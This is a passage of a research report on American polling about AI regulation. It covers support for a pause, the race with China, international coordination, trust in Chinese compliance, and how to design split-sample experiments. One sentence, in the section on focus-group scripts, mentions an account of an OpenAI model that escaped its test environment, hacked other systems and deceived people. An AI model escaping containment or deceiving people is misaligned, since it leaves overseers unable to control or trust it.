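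It is much less clear whether people believe that stricter AI rules would make the United States fall behind China, because the pollsters did not ask. Many respondents may have expected to get both safety and the lead. Change Research found in March 2025 that a majority of voters supported maintaining America's lead and slowing China's development, and a majority also supported stricter rules at home. In Gallup's survey, where 80% put rules before speed, 79% called it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. If the same people answered both questions, at least 59% gave both answers. The two answers are consistent, but someone who gives both has not agreed to give up the lead. Others may have seen no lead to give up, since just 12% of Gallup's respondents believed that the United States was moving ahead of other countries in AI, and 22% believed that it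 was falling behind.

These polls do not test whether people who favor careful development or stricter rules would also support a halt, which they might consider excessive. The AI Policy Institute's June survey gives some idea, because it asked the same people to choose between safety review and speed and, later, between a ban on more powerful AI and guardrails. Of the whole sample, 69% chose safety review and 21% chose the ban. At most about three in ten of those who chose review could therefore have also chosen the ban, and the rest preferred guardrails or could not decide.

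The preference for safety rules over a ban seems fairly stable. The AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines* (2025) reports that in a January 2025 survey of 1,228 people, 20% preferred a ban and 58% preferred safety mandates, under which a government board would have to certify a model before its release. When the alternative was no regulation, 48% chose the ban and 18% chose no regulation, compared with 63% and 17% in June 2026. The increase in support for the ban came almost entirely from the undecided, who fell from 34% to 19%. The institute changed the wording slightly between the surveys and switched to a sample of likely voters, so some of the rise may not be real. Still, more people seem to prefer a ban to no regulation, while the share who prefer it to safety rules has hardly changed.

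Daniel Colson, the institute's director, told TIME in 2024 that in his reading of the polling, "stopping AI development is not seen as an option". Given the institute's aims, he had no obvious motive to play down support for a halt. Respondents did easily prefer a ban to no regulation, and advocates of a pause could fairly argue that this is the realistic choice, since Congress may never pass adequate guardrails. But the institute did not tell respondents that China would carry on building, so the result does not show that Americans would support a unilateral pause.

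The size of the lag matters too. If America were eight months ahead of China and both were progressing at the same speed, rules that slowed American developers by a tenth would reduce its lead by a little over a month in a year, leaving it almost seven months ahead. If America instead stopped for that year while China continued, it would end the year four months behind. These figures are invented, but a halt would lose more ground than rules that only slow developers over the same period, because it loses a full month of progress for every month it lasts. A voter who accepted "potentially" losing the lead for the sake of rules may have been picturing something like the smaller loss.

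Americans might still support a unilateral pause. A voter who thinks AI may kill everyone has little reason to want the US to lead in building it. The share who would accept a pause that let China overtake the US might be lower than the 30% who chose stopping in Quinnipiac's poll, or higher if people heard a frightening enough account of the risks. To find out, a pollster would have to ask whether people would support a US pause if China continued.

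### How much Americans want to lead

Pew Research Center has asked directly how much American leadership in AI matters, and the result also depends on how the response scale is divided. *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that, of 3,488 adults surveyed from 22 to 28 June, 43% considered leadership extremely or very important and 22% considered it not too important or not at all important. Pew's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) gives the separate figures as 22% "extremely", 21% "very" and 34% "somewhat". More than three-quarters of Americans therefore think leadership is at least somewhat important, but fewer than half think it is very or extremely important.

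Among Republicans and people who lean Republican, 54% called leadership extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic. The age gap was wider, with 56% of adults aged 65 and over saying this compared with 26% of those under 30. Men were more likely to say this than women (50% to 36%), and graduates were more likely to than people without a degree (50% to 39%).

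Researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, concluded more emphatically that the public agreed with the White House that AI was a contest the country must win. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) describes a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 people on its American Life Panel. They rated the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). The most common score by far was 10, chosen by 37%, and 72% chose 6 or more. When asked how concerned they would be if China became the world leader, 38% chose 10 and 72% again chose 6 or more.

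"Must win" is a strong reading of RAND's rating, because people often give a 10 to anything they clearly approve of, and RAND did not ask what they would sacrifice for leadership. Pew used labelled answers, which made moderate views easier to express, and about a third of people chose "somewhat". In RAND's data, people who were more familiar with AI rated American leadership as more important, after adjustment for age, sex and education, but they were no more worried about China. The researchers inferred that many Americans want leadership for the opportunities AI offers, and that fear of Chinese leadership comes from a broader sense of rivalry. If they are right, the wish to lead could strengthen as more people use AI, whatever China does.

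More Americans place high importance on keeping AI under human control than on competing with China. In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. About half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Respondents rated each aim separately and did not have to choose between them. Labow reports that similar shares of Republicans and Democrats gave priority to human control, workers and innovation, while Republicans cared more about competing with other countries. One respondent, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that she did not see why America should follow China on the reasoning that "they're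 doing it, so we have to do it".

*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reported a similar ranking from a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign. The campaign is a coalition of creative workers whose livelihoods AI threatens, so it has an interest in that result, but AP-NORC, which has no such interest, found the same order.

Evidence that Americans want to win the race goes beyond importance ratings, and some of it comes from the AI Policy Institute, which has every reason to prefer the opposite finding. When the institute asked in June 2026 which goal of AI policy mattered more, 71% chose keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and "maintaining America's strategic advantage", while 17% chose giving developers the freedom to innovate and bring AI's benefits to the public. Among Democrats, 77% chose the first goal, as did 74% of Republicans. In the same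 survey, 64% supported export controls on AI software and hardware for China, Russia and other adversaries, and 16% opposed them.

At the end of January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek had startled markets with a capable, low-cost model, an I&I/TIPP poll of 1,478 adults found that about 60% were concerned that China might surpass the United States in AI. In the same poll, 54% wanted the government to invest more to stay competitive, while 30% did not. *A 'Sputnik moment'?* (2025), the pollster's own article reprinted by The Daily BS, reports majority support for more investment among both Democrats (53%) and Republicans (61%). When Fox News asked voters in April 2026 whether AI helped or hurt various parts of life, American competitiveness was the only one that more said it helped (38%) than hurt (32%).

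On this view, large majorities support caution because they do not expect it to lose America the lead. Majority support disappears when a pollster says that it might, as Politico did. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, has also found that mentioning China softens support for limits. In its 2024 polling, a plurality saw the Chinese Communist Party becoming the world leader in AI as a greater danger to American safety than rapid development at home. If a president halted American work and China then took the lead, the support voters had expressed would have been for a policy they did not expect to have that result.

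This is a good argument against reading support for a unilateral pause into the trade-off polls, but a weaker one for deregulation, which is how opponents of AI rules would like to use it. People who want to win need not want to go faster, since a country can also keep its lead by holding its rival back. In the institute's January 2025 survey, 45% preferred to keep the lead over China through export controls and security requirements, 25% preferred subsidies and lighter regulation, and 30% were unsure. Republicans preferred the controls by 45% to 27%, almost as wide a margin as among Democrats. These results are compatible with support for restraint at home combined with restrictions on China, but voters who favour export controls to stay ahead have no evident reason to favour stopping at home unless the controls would stop China too.

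## American support for pausing together with other countries

A pause that included China would remove most of the fear of falling behind, and most campaigners want that kind of pause. But no known American poll since 2023 has included a question about a pause that depends on China or any other rival agreeing to one, or about a treaty to pause AI or ban superintelligence. Some pollster may have asked about these in a survey that few people noticed.

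Pollsters have asked Americans about halting AI and about working with other countries on AI, but not about halting it together with other countries. The closest evidence comes from these two groups of polls and from a few questions about whether Americans trust China.

### Opposition to superintelligence

In late September 2026, Bryson Gillette polled 1,000 registered voters about superintelligent AI, which it defined as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Voters who oppose companies building superintelligence could still disagree about how to respond if a Chinese company built it anyway. Some might want a treaty, while others might want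 the American government to build it first.

More than two-thirds of voters agreed with the Sanders–Casar proposal for a pause and a superintelligence ban, according to a September poll that Common Dreams reported. An act of Congress can bind only companies subject to US law, so agreeing with the bill is closer to accepting a unilateral pause than a coordinated one. Many respondents probably didn't think about China.

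The other polls that autumn either presented foreign countries as competitors (the AP-NORC poll that Labow reported and the Politico poll that Goddard quoted) or did not mention them (the Quinnipiac University Poll, in its options for stopping and slowing down).

The 2025 survey that found 64% support for an immediate pause came somewhat closer to linking a pause with international cooperation, because it also asked who should determine how advanced AI develops. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations as the three most popular answers, with technology companies fourth. But a scientific organisation cannot oblige a government to stop, and the answers to the two questions do not show whether anyone's support for a pause depended on other countries joining it.

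### Sharing rules with other countries

Two pollsters asked about shared international rules for AI in the spring and summer of 2026. In May, Fox News (2026) asked whether the United States "should coordinate AI regulations with other countries or should it act independently". Interviewers rotated the order of the two answers and pressed anyone who said "both" to pick one. Respondents split 51% to 49%, which was too close to show which side was ahead.

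Although voters overall split evenly, six in ten Democrats chose coordination and six in ten Republicans chose acting independently, according to Balara. Independents divided 50–50. Each party supplied about 400 respondents, so the gap of about 20 points between them is well outside the margin of error of about seven points on that difference. Differences by age were smaller. Voters aged 65 and over preferred coordination by 54% to 45%, and those under 30 divided 49% to 50%, but the older group's nine-point lead is within the margin of error for a group of its likely size.

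A month later, the AI Policy Institute asked about "shared safety standards" and found 55% in support, 26% opposed and 19% unsure. Its question compared the idea to international agreements on nuclear technology and aviation safety. Respondents then read that supporters think coordinating with allies would make standards more effective and stop companies from moving to countries with weaker rules, while opponents fear foreign influence over American companies and slower progress "while adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions". Democrats supported the standards by 55% to 28%, Republicans by 49% to 33% and independents by 60% to 16%.

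Excluding unsure respondents, 66% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans in this poll supported shared standards. That six-point difference is well inside the margin of error for groups of this size. In Fox's poll, six in ten Democrats and four in ten Republicans chose coordination, a difference of about 20 points. Most of the change between the two polls is among Republicans.

The most likely reason for the difference is the alternative each poll offered. Fox offered "act independently", which a Republican voter may like on principle, whatever the subject. The AI Policy Institute offered only support or opposition, after mentioning two kinds of agreement that most people accept without much thought. "Standards" may also sound less burdensome than "regulations". Fox drew its voters at random while the institute used web panels, but that would not obviously change only one party's answers. Independents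 can't be compared, because Fox counts people who lean towards a party as members of it, while the institute counts them as independents.

Neither question describes a pause, and the AI Policy Institute's question is close to the opposite of a conditional one, because in it China is the country that carries on. Respondents who read the opponents' argument and still said yes were accepting standards that China might ignore.

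The institute's survey gives a rough range for how many people want both restraint and cooperation, because the same sample answered questions about each. In it, 63% preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation, and 55% supported shared standards, so the overlap is between 18% and 55% of the sample. When the alternative to the ban was guardrails, 21% preferred the ban, so the overlap could be anywhere from 0% to 21%. Even people who support both policies separately might not support a ban that America negotiated with other countries.

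### Allies and rivals

"Other countries" can mean the United Kingdom or China, which Americans see very differently. In YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026), a May 2026 survey of 1,068 adult citizens, 76% called the United Kingdom friendly or an ally and 11% called it unfriendly or an enemy, compared with 22% and 54% for China.

Vigers and Lall report that in Gallup's 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, 42% of adults wanted the United States to advance AI with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19% with a smaller group of its closest allies, and 14% on its own. The remaining quarter chose none of these. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to choose the broad coalition (58% to 30%), but only 19% of Republicans wanted the United States to work alone.

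About six in ten Americans wanted partners for developing AI, and all the partners they could choose were friendly countries. In the same survey, 85% agreed that a global competition for the most advanced AI was already under way. Many respondents may have seen working with allies as a way to win that competition, and someone with that view could strongly support multilateral cooperation while firmly opposing a pause.

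An agreement among allies also addresses different concerns from one with a rival. Suppose the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to stop training more powerful systems. Each could be fairly confident that the others would comply, and none would gain much on the others while the agreement lasted. But China would be free to continue, so an American worried about China would have the same objection as to a unilateral pause. The allies could put pressure on China, for example by refusing to sell it advanced chips, but China would not have agreed to pause.

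A pause that China also observes answers the objection about China, because both countries give up the same thing at the same time. But it requires either confidence that a government most Americans regard as unfriendly would comply, or a way to find out if it didn't. Some voters may be happy to share standards with Britain but want no agreement with China, while others may see no point in an agreement that leaves out the only serious competitor. The questions from Fox, the AI Policy Institute and Gallup cannot distinguish between these two groups.

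RAND researchers Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) drew a more hopeful conclusion from their spring 2025 survey in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*. They asked who respondents would "trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight necessary, and none of the above. Most respondents had said that American leadership mattered a great deal and that Chinese leadership would worry them, but more than half of those who chose a substantive option picked one of the two partnerships. The researchers inferred that many Americans trust international bodies to oversee AI even while they see it as a national contest.

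That is probably true of some Americans, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. A public-private partnership can be entirely American, so adding its supporters to those of the multinational option doesn't show a majority for international control. The multinational option also doesn't specify whether China would be a member. The most popular answer was "none of the above". The researchers treat it as declining to answer, but it may equally have come from people who had considered the list and trusted nobody on it. In Quinnipiac's poll, for instance, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

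The study also used a statistical model to relate each person's choice to their other answers. We compared its estimates for the US government and a multinational partnership. For each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership, on a ten-point scale, the odds of choosing the US government over the partnership were about 20% higher, other answers being equal. For each extra point in how important people considered monitoring advanced AI, the odds shifted about 10% towards the partnership.

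These are associations, and the estimates are uncertain, but they suggest that answers to a question about a joint pause would depend on which of the two fears the pollster brought to mind first. The people who worried most about Chinese dominance tended to prefer American control, even though a mutual pause is supposed to reassure them.

### A treaty on autonomous weapons

The one American poll that asked about an actual treaty to stop a kind of AI was about a weapons treaty. The Program for Public Consultation, at the University of Maryland, questioned 1,202 adults from online opt-in panels between 30 July and 7 August 2025. Unusually, respondents read a briefing on each proposal, then arguments for and against, which experts from both sides had reviewed, before giving a verdict.

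According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 74% of respondents wanted the United States to work for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which can fire on targets without human control. The proposal included an international agency to enforce the ban. Support was similar among Republicans (75%) and Democrats (77%). Overall support was down from 81% in March 2024, a larger drop than sampling error would easily explain.

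Respondents read the argument against this treaty that if America placed constraints on itself and its allies, enemies who chose to use such weapons could gain the upper hand. Opponents of an AI pause raise the same objection. At least 60% found the argument convincing, but 74% went on to favour the treaty, so at least 34% of the sample did both. More than half of those convinced by the argument therefore still supported the treaty. This is the best available evidence that people can worry about rivals and still support an international agreement.

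The 74% support for the weapons treaty is not a good estimate of support for an AI pause. Banning autonomous weapons leaves a country with all its other weapons and has no visible downside for the public, whereas a pause would delay medical and commercial uses of AI along with the dangerous ones. Many people also find the idea of a machine that decides to kill repugnant, and would want to ban it even if no other country did. The briefing material, from the Program for Public Consultation (2025), also described some experts' concerns that highly autonomous AI programs could become uncontrollable, and noted that other experts disagree. That concern motivates most proposals for a pause, but the treaty in the survey addressed it only in weapons.

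| Date | Poll | What countries would do together | Partners | Overall result | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Vigers and Lall | Develop AI | Broad group of allies, closest allies, or none | 42%, 19%, 14% | 58% for the broad group | 30% for the broad group |
| July–August 2025 | Program for Public Consultation | Ban autonomous weapons by treaty | Not specified | 74% in favour | 77% | 75% |
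| May 2026 | Fox News | Coordinate AI regulations | Not specified | 51–49 | About 60% | About 40% |
| June 2026 | AI Policy Institute | Share safety standards | Allies, in the supporters' argument | 55–26 | 55% | 49% |

None of these polls named China as a partner. In an older poll, from 2018, respondents weakly agreed that the United States should cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an AI arms race, according to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*.

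### Trust in China to comply

Americans may support a mutual pause without expecting China to honour it. Opponents of an agreement can point to a finding from the conservative America's New Majority Project that 74% of Americans do not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with potential international agreements to limit AI, while only 4% have a great deal of trust. The share who do not trust it was 82% among Republicans, 75% among swing voters and 66% among Democrats.

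The project's summary is undated, but it mentions the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in 2022, and it was online by July 2024. The poll therefore falls between those two dates and is more than two years old. Since then, China has produced much stronger AI systems and Trump has held a summit with Xi Jinping, and either could have changed people's minds. In Fox's May 2026 poll, 52% thought Xi had got more of what he wanted from the summit and 46% thought Trump had.

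The YouGov survey from the same month shows no sign that distrust has faded, though it had no question about an AI agreement. In that survey, 54% saw China as unfriendly or an enemy, and 53% said American companies should not share AI research with Chinese companies, while 10% said they should. The objection is partly specific to AI, since 39% were willing to share medical research. Yet more people wanted a closer relationship with China (35%) than a more distant one (15%).

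The wording of the trust question probably pushed the figure up somewhat. "Chinese Communist Party" is a harsher name than "China", and the question as summarised mentions no inspections or penalties, so respondents had to judge whether Beijing would keep its word without them. Few people would trust any rival to do that. Governments sign arms-control agreements with rivals they distrust, and insist on inspections because of that distrust.

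Distrusting China also doesn't always mean opposing restraint. When first asked, with no mention of China, 66% of the project's respondents preferred policies that limit rapid AI development in the United States. If 74% distrusted the Chinese government to comply with an agreement, at least 40% of the sample must have held both views. Some may have wanted limits at home whatever China did. Others may have changed their minds when the survey mentioned China, as some respondents did.

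### Wanting a joint pause and expecting cheating

A voter might be glad if America and China both stopped building more powerful AI, but put the chance that China would keep an agreement at 30%. Her views are coherent and probably common, though her answers to pollsters would look contradictory.

Some poll questions, such as Verasight's, don't mention rival countries. A respondent who supports a pause only if every country stops would have to guess whether China would keep to the agreement. She could reasonably answer "not sure", and readers of the poll would think she had no opinion.

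Trade-off questions are easier for her when the cautious option is mild. She would choose careful development in the December 2025 Fox poll that Balara reported, but she might well resist slowing down in Politico's poll.

A respondent could appear to support international agreement in her answers to the joint-action questions. She could tell Fox's pollsters that she favours coordination while thinking of Europe, and she could back shared standards with allies because she expects them to comply. She could also be among the 74% who don't trust the Chinese government, so both advocates and opponents of a treaty could cite her answers accurately.

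Nobody appears to have asked her whether she would support a pause if China paused too. She would say yes if she took the condition to mean that China would actually pause, but probably no if she took it to mean that China had promised to pause.

Some invented numbers show why, and what verification might change. Suppose she values a mutual pause that holds at +10, the present course at 0, and a pause that only America keeps at −20. An agreement with no monitoring is then worth

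0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−20) = −11

to her, so she prefers the present course. In general, with a gain G from an agreement that holds and a loss L from one that the other side breaks, she should accept only if the chance of compliance is above L / (G + L). Here that is 20 / 30, or about 67%, far above the 30% she gives China.

If the agreement includes monitoring of data centres in both countries, and America may resume work as soon as the monitors find a breach, her calculation changes. She still thinks China will probably cheat, but America would lose only a little ground before finding out, so the loss falls from 20 to 3. The agreement is now worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 3 = 0.9, and the chance of compliance she needs falls to 3 / 13, or about 23%. She would switch from opposing the agreement to supporting it without trusting China any more than before.

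A poll about trust therefore can't predict support for a treaty with monitoring, because monitoring can limit the damage from cheating. It might also make cheating less likely, which would strengthen the case. But she has to believe that the monitoring works. If she thought that monitors would miss half of all breaches, the expected loss from cheating would be 11.5, the agreement would be worth about −5, and she would oppose it again.

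It is unknown whether real respondents behave like this. No known American poll describes a pause agreement with monitoring to some people and without it to others. The treaty on autonomous weapons, which had an enforcement agency, was popular, but the Program for Public Consultation's summary gives no result for a treaty without one. It is therefore unclear whether the agency reassured people or they hardly noticed it.

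A promise of verification could put some Americans off, because monitoring would have to be mutual and Chinese inspectors or their instruments would be watching American data centres. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, 70% supported making AI companies adopt strong cybersecurity to keep foreign governments from accessing their technology, and 14% opposed it. Those supporters might not object to a count of the chips in a building, but a pollster who mentioned "inspections" without explaining what inspectors would see could easily alarm them. Republicans, who were more distrustful of China and keener on acting independently, might be the most likely to react this way.

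A pollster could cheaply test whether mutual monitoring changes support for a US–China pause by describing the same pause to everyone and adding monitoring for a random half. In a poll of 1,000 people, the margin of error on the difference between the halves would be about six points, small enough to show whether monitoring affects many people's answers.

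## Tests of whether words about rivals change the answers

Polls that present a Chinese lead as a consequence of caution usually find less support for caution than polls that don't mention China. This difference doesn't establish that mentioning China reduces support, because the polls also differ in other ways.

Gallup's question, which did not mention rivals in its answers, drew 80% for caution, and Napolitan's, which raised the prospect of China leading, drew 43%. The 37-point gap combines any effect of naming China with the effects of a later date, a sample of voters instead of all adults, the word "strict", and a question about risks instead of preferences. Nobody can separate these effects.

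The same problem arises when two polls seem to differ by only one phrase. The Jamestown Foundation's *Survey How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI* compares YouGov's pause poll with the Rethink Priorities replication and highlights the change from "more than 1,000" technology leaders to "some". That change may not fully explain the lower support in the replication, because the two polls also used different pools of volunteers.

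The effect of mentioning a rival is also hard to isolate when a survey uses only one wording. People who opposed shared safety standards in the AI Policy Institute's survey may have been reacting to the line about China, to another objection in the same question, or to neither. The survey had no second version that left out China.

### Asking the same people twice

A pollster can remove most of these differences by asking the same people the same question twice, with a message about China in between. America's New Majority Project did this in the poll that also measured distrust of Chinese compliance. At first, 19% of respondents preferred policies that allow rapid AI development and 66% preferred limits. After the pollsters had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 33% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible and 50% preferred limits.

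The lead for limits therefore shrank from 47 points to 17. If the same people answered both times, at least 16 of every 66 who first preferred limits, about a quarter, changed their answer a few minutes later. Half the sample still preferred limits right after considering the main argument against them.

This method needs fewer respondents because it compares each person's answers before and after the message. If 1,000 people answered, and 16% switched to fast development while 2% switched away from it, the margin of error on the 14-point change would be about 2.5 points. If the pollster had instead split the 1,000 into two groups and shown the message to only one, the margin on the same gap would be more than five points. The project's summary gives no sample size, but unless the sample was very small, chance can't plausibly explain a shift this large.

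Bias is more of a worry. A person who answers a question, considers a threat from China and then meets the question again can easily guess that the pollster expects a new answer, and some people will give one. Others will repeat their first answer to avoid seeming inconsistent, which hides some real changes of mind. These two tendencies bias the results in opposite directions, and nobody knows which was stronger here. The message was also one-sided, at least as the project summarises it, because it apparently didn't tell respondents that China might accept limits as well.

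A control group would have partly settled this, but the project reports none. The pollster could have asked some respondents the question twice, with an unrelated passage in between, and subtracted any drift in their answers from the 14 points. The question was also about limits on rapid development rather than a pause, so the result doesn't directly measure how many people would stop supporting a pause after hearing about China.

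### Random groups and one message each

A split-sample experiment can test whether wording changes the answers. A computer randomly assigns each respondent one wording, so the groups are alike on average in party, age, mood and every other trait, including those nobody thought to measure. The groups come from the same panel and answer during the same days. Each person sees only one version, so they have no earlier answer to defend or revise. If the groups' answers then differ by more than chance allows, the wording caused the difference. This holds even for an opt-in panel, because random assignment spreads any oddities of the volunteers evenly across the groups, although the public at large might react somewhat more or less strongly.

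The best-known experiment of this kind on AI and China, reported by Zhang and Dafoe (2019) in *Artificial Intelligence*, dates from June 2018, nearly five years before GPT-4. YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for them. They registered their analysis in advance, so they could not choose a method to fit the results.

Every respondent read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing more. A second group read a nationalist argument for much heavier investment to stay ahead, with a quotation from a leaked memo that likened China's effort to the Manhattan Project. A third group read about the risk of war, including the possibility that both countries would deploy military AI they could not understand or control, and a quotation from Elon Musk warning of a third world war. The last group read the same passage with a quotation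 from Stephen Hawking in place of Musk's. Hawking feared that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation but thought that, with proper management, researchers could make it serve the good of the world.

Everyone then gave an opinion on two statements, in random order. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that worsened the arms race. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B* gives the answers by group.

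| Message | People | Invest more in military AI (agree–disagree) | Cooperate with China (agree–disagree) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 510 | 49–14 | 49–16 |
| Nationalist | 505 | 48–17 | 46–19 |
| Risk of war, with Musk | 493 | 46–20 | 50–16 |
| Risk of war, with Hawking | 492 | 50–13 | 51–15 |

Weighted percentages; the rest were neutral or did not know.

The Musk version of the war message reduced support for military investment, the only effect the researchers could distinguish from chance. Agreement fell by about three percentage points and disagreement rose by about six. GovAI's chapter on the experiment reports a 27% decrease, which seems to refer to the average score on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement). The published tables show that score falling from about 0.61 to 0.45, a 27% decrease, if "don't know" counts as an average answer, as it did in the researchers'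 method.

None of the messages changed agreement with cooperation by as much as three points. They also did not seem to change who was willing to answer. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* shows "don't know" rates between 12% and 15% in every group for both statements. The appendix also shows that support for more military AI was almost unrelated to support for cooperating with China, with a correlation of −0.05.

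The evidence for even the one effect is weak. Three messages and two statements make six comparisons with the group that read no message. If no message had any effect, at least one of six independent comparisons would still pass the usual significance test about a quarter of the time. A rough calculation from the published tables suggests that the war message's effect would not be significant after correcting for all six comparisons. Two messages with the same passage about catastrophic accidents also had very different results, which is odd. Musk's words may have been more frightening and Hawking's more hopeful, or the difference may be due to chance.

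A bigger limitation for anyone interested in a pause is that all four groups had read about China before they answered, so the experiment tested only what further messages added. The nationalist message may have had so little effect because the comparison group already knew that China was racing. Zhang and Dafoe's survey also included a much simpler wording test, which asked whether "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" are technologies that need careful management. More than eight in ten agreed overall, and the wording made no detectable difference.

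### Experiments since 2023

No known experiment since 2023 has told one random group that a rival would pause AI development and another that the rival would continue. The closest is a study of international agreements, *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, for which Gallego, Kuo and Raviv surveyed 45,135 people in the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, India and China between June and August 2024. In their conjoint experiment, respondents compared two proposals with randomly chosen features. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one added to a proposal's popularity.

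The proposed agreements varied in four ways. They included between 40 and 160 of the world's 195 countries. They were written by the United Nations, the European Union, the United States, China, or India and Brazil. Enforcement was global, multilateral, domestic or absent. Each agreement addressed one problem, such as misuse of personal data or autonomous weapons. Respondents preferred agreements that had more members, were led by the United Nations, or included some form of enforcement.

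The preference for broad membership is what one would expect of people who dislike restraining themselves while others carry on. But respondents had no way of knowing whether an agreement of 40 or 160 countries included China. The smallest agreement had 40 members, so respondents never compared acting together with acting alone. The agreements also governed AI without halting it.

In *Reciprocity and Public Opposition to Foreign Direct Investment*, Chilton, Milner and Tingley (2017) ran experiments in the United States and China to test how far opposition to foreign takeovers of domestic companies depends on whether the foreign country treats such investment in a similar way. A pollster could easily adapt these experiments to ask about an AI pause instead of a takeover.

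Firms that test political messages have studied the subject less formally. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to scripts about AI risk. Some of the conservative men worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would bind China to do the same, and most of those who did supported a binding international agreement. The polls have missed people like these, who object to acting alone but would accept acting together, though a handful of focus groups can't show how common they are.

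The two rounds also show how easy it is to credit wording for a result when nobody has isolated its effect. In July, the script based its case for catastrophic risk on warnings by heads of AI companies, which did not convince conservatives. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked others and deceived people, and reported a sizable gain in persuasion. The new account may well explain the gain, but the August groups also met later, and the firm had rewritten other parts of the script, dropping the claim that AI makes people dumber and admitting openly that the risks sound like science fiction.

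*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a randomised test. Its author asked 42 members of a LessWrong chat channel to estimate the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China. About half of them first imagined being president and learning that a Chinese AI system had begun to improve itself rapidly. If the estimates had a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, which is plausible for such guesses, the margin of error on the difference between two groups of 21 would be about 15 points. Readers of an AI forum also differ from the general public, so even a clear result would not carry over to voters.

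### How many people a test needs

With two groups of n people each, and support somewhere near 50%, the margin of error on the gap between them is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / n).

If a poll asks 500 people each wording, the 95% margin of error on the difference in support is about 6.2 points. A gap between 56% support with one wording and 51% with the other could therefore be due to chance.

Planning a test takes a larger sample than this suggests, because a gap that really is six points will come out smaller than six in about half of all surveys. Researchers usually ask for 80% power, which means a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect that exists. The number needed in each group is then

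n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / d²

where d is the size of the effect as a fraction and 0.84 is the allowance for 80% power. For an effect of five points, n = 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.0025 = 1,568, or roughly 1,570 people in each group.

| True effect | People needed per wording |
|---|---|
| 14 points | 200 |
| 10 points | 390 |
| 5 points | 1,570 |
| 3 points | 4,360 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times the sample. A shift as large as the 14 points in the New Majority Project's poll would show up in quite a small experiment. With 500 respondents per group, a pollster could reliably detect effects of about nine points or more. A true effect of five points would be statistically significant only about a third of the time, and the estimate would then be too high, because only gaps above about six points are significant at that sample size.

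The null results from Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 experiment make a very large effect unlikely but don't rule out a moderate one. Each group had about 500 people. Agreement with military investment was 1.6 points lower among those given the nationalist message than among those who weren't, with a margin of error of about six points, so the true effect could have been anywhere from a fall of eight points to a rise of nearly five.

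Weighting increases the number of interviews an experiment needs. With weights as heavy as those in the AI Policy Institute's June survey, an experiment would need about 2,900 interviews per wording to match 1,570 unweighted ones. That is expensive for a campaign group, but a firm that can question 20,000 people about a six-month pause could easily do it.

### A design with three groups

Two groups would show whether mentioning a rival matters. Three can also show which way people lean when nobody tells them what the rival will do. All respondents would read the same proposal, for example that the United States stop building AI systems more powerful than today's until research shows them to be safe, with one argument for it and one against. The last sentence before the question would then differ:

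- Group A reads nothing about other countries.
- Group B reads, "Suppose that China continued to build more powerful systems."
- Group C reads, "Suppose that China also stopped building more powerful systems."

The three groups answer the same question, with "support", "oppose" and "not sure" as the options. The pollster should choose the main comparison before the survey begins. With 1,570 people in each group, or 4,710 in all, the pollster could detect a five-point effect in any one comparison. Testing all three pairs while guarding against a false positive in any of them would require about 2,100 people per group.

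In an invented example, support is 60% in group A, 45% in group B and 70% in group C. The 25-point gap between B and C is the effect of China's behaviour on support for an American pause. Group A measures the same thing as existing polls that don't mention a rival. Its result is closer to C's than to B's, which suggests that respondents pictured something closer to a mutual pause. It doesn't show that 60% of them pictured one, because some may have had no scenario in mind.

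If groups A and B showed equal support, respondents either already assumed that China would continue or did not care whether it did. Higher support in group C would show that they had assumed it, because people who do not care what China does would not be swayed by its stopping. If A and C showed equal support and B showed much less, polls that do not mention a rival would be overstating support for a unilateral pause by the full difference between A and B.

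Group C is told that China has stopped, not just promised to, so distrust of Chinese compliance should not lower support. The result for C is therefore close to the most support a joint pause could get. A pollster with money for a fourth group could tell its members that China had signed an agreement to stop.

### Why naming a rival might change an answer

If a test finds that support for a pause falls when respondents are told China will continue developing AI, campaigners would want to know why, because the reason determines how to regain that support. Four explanations are plausible.

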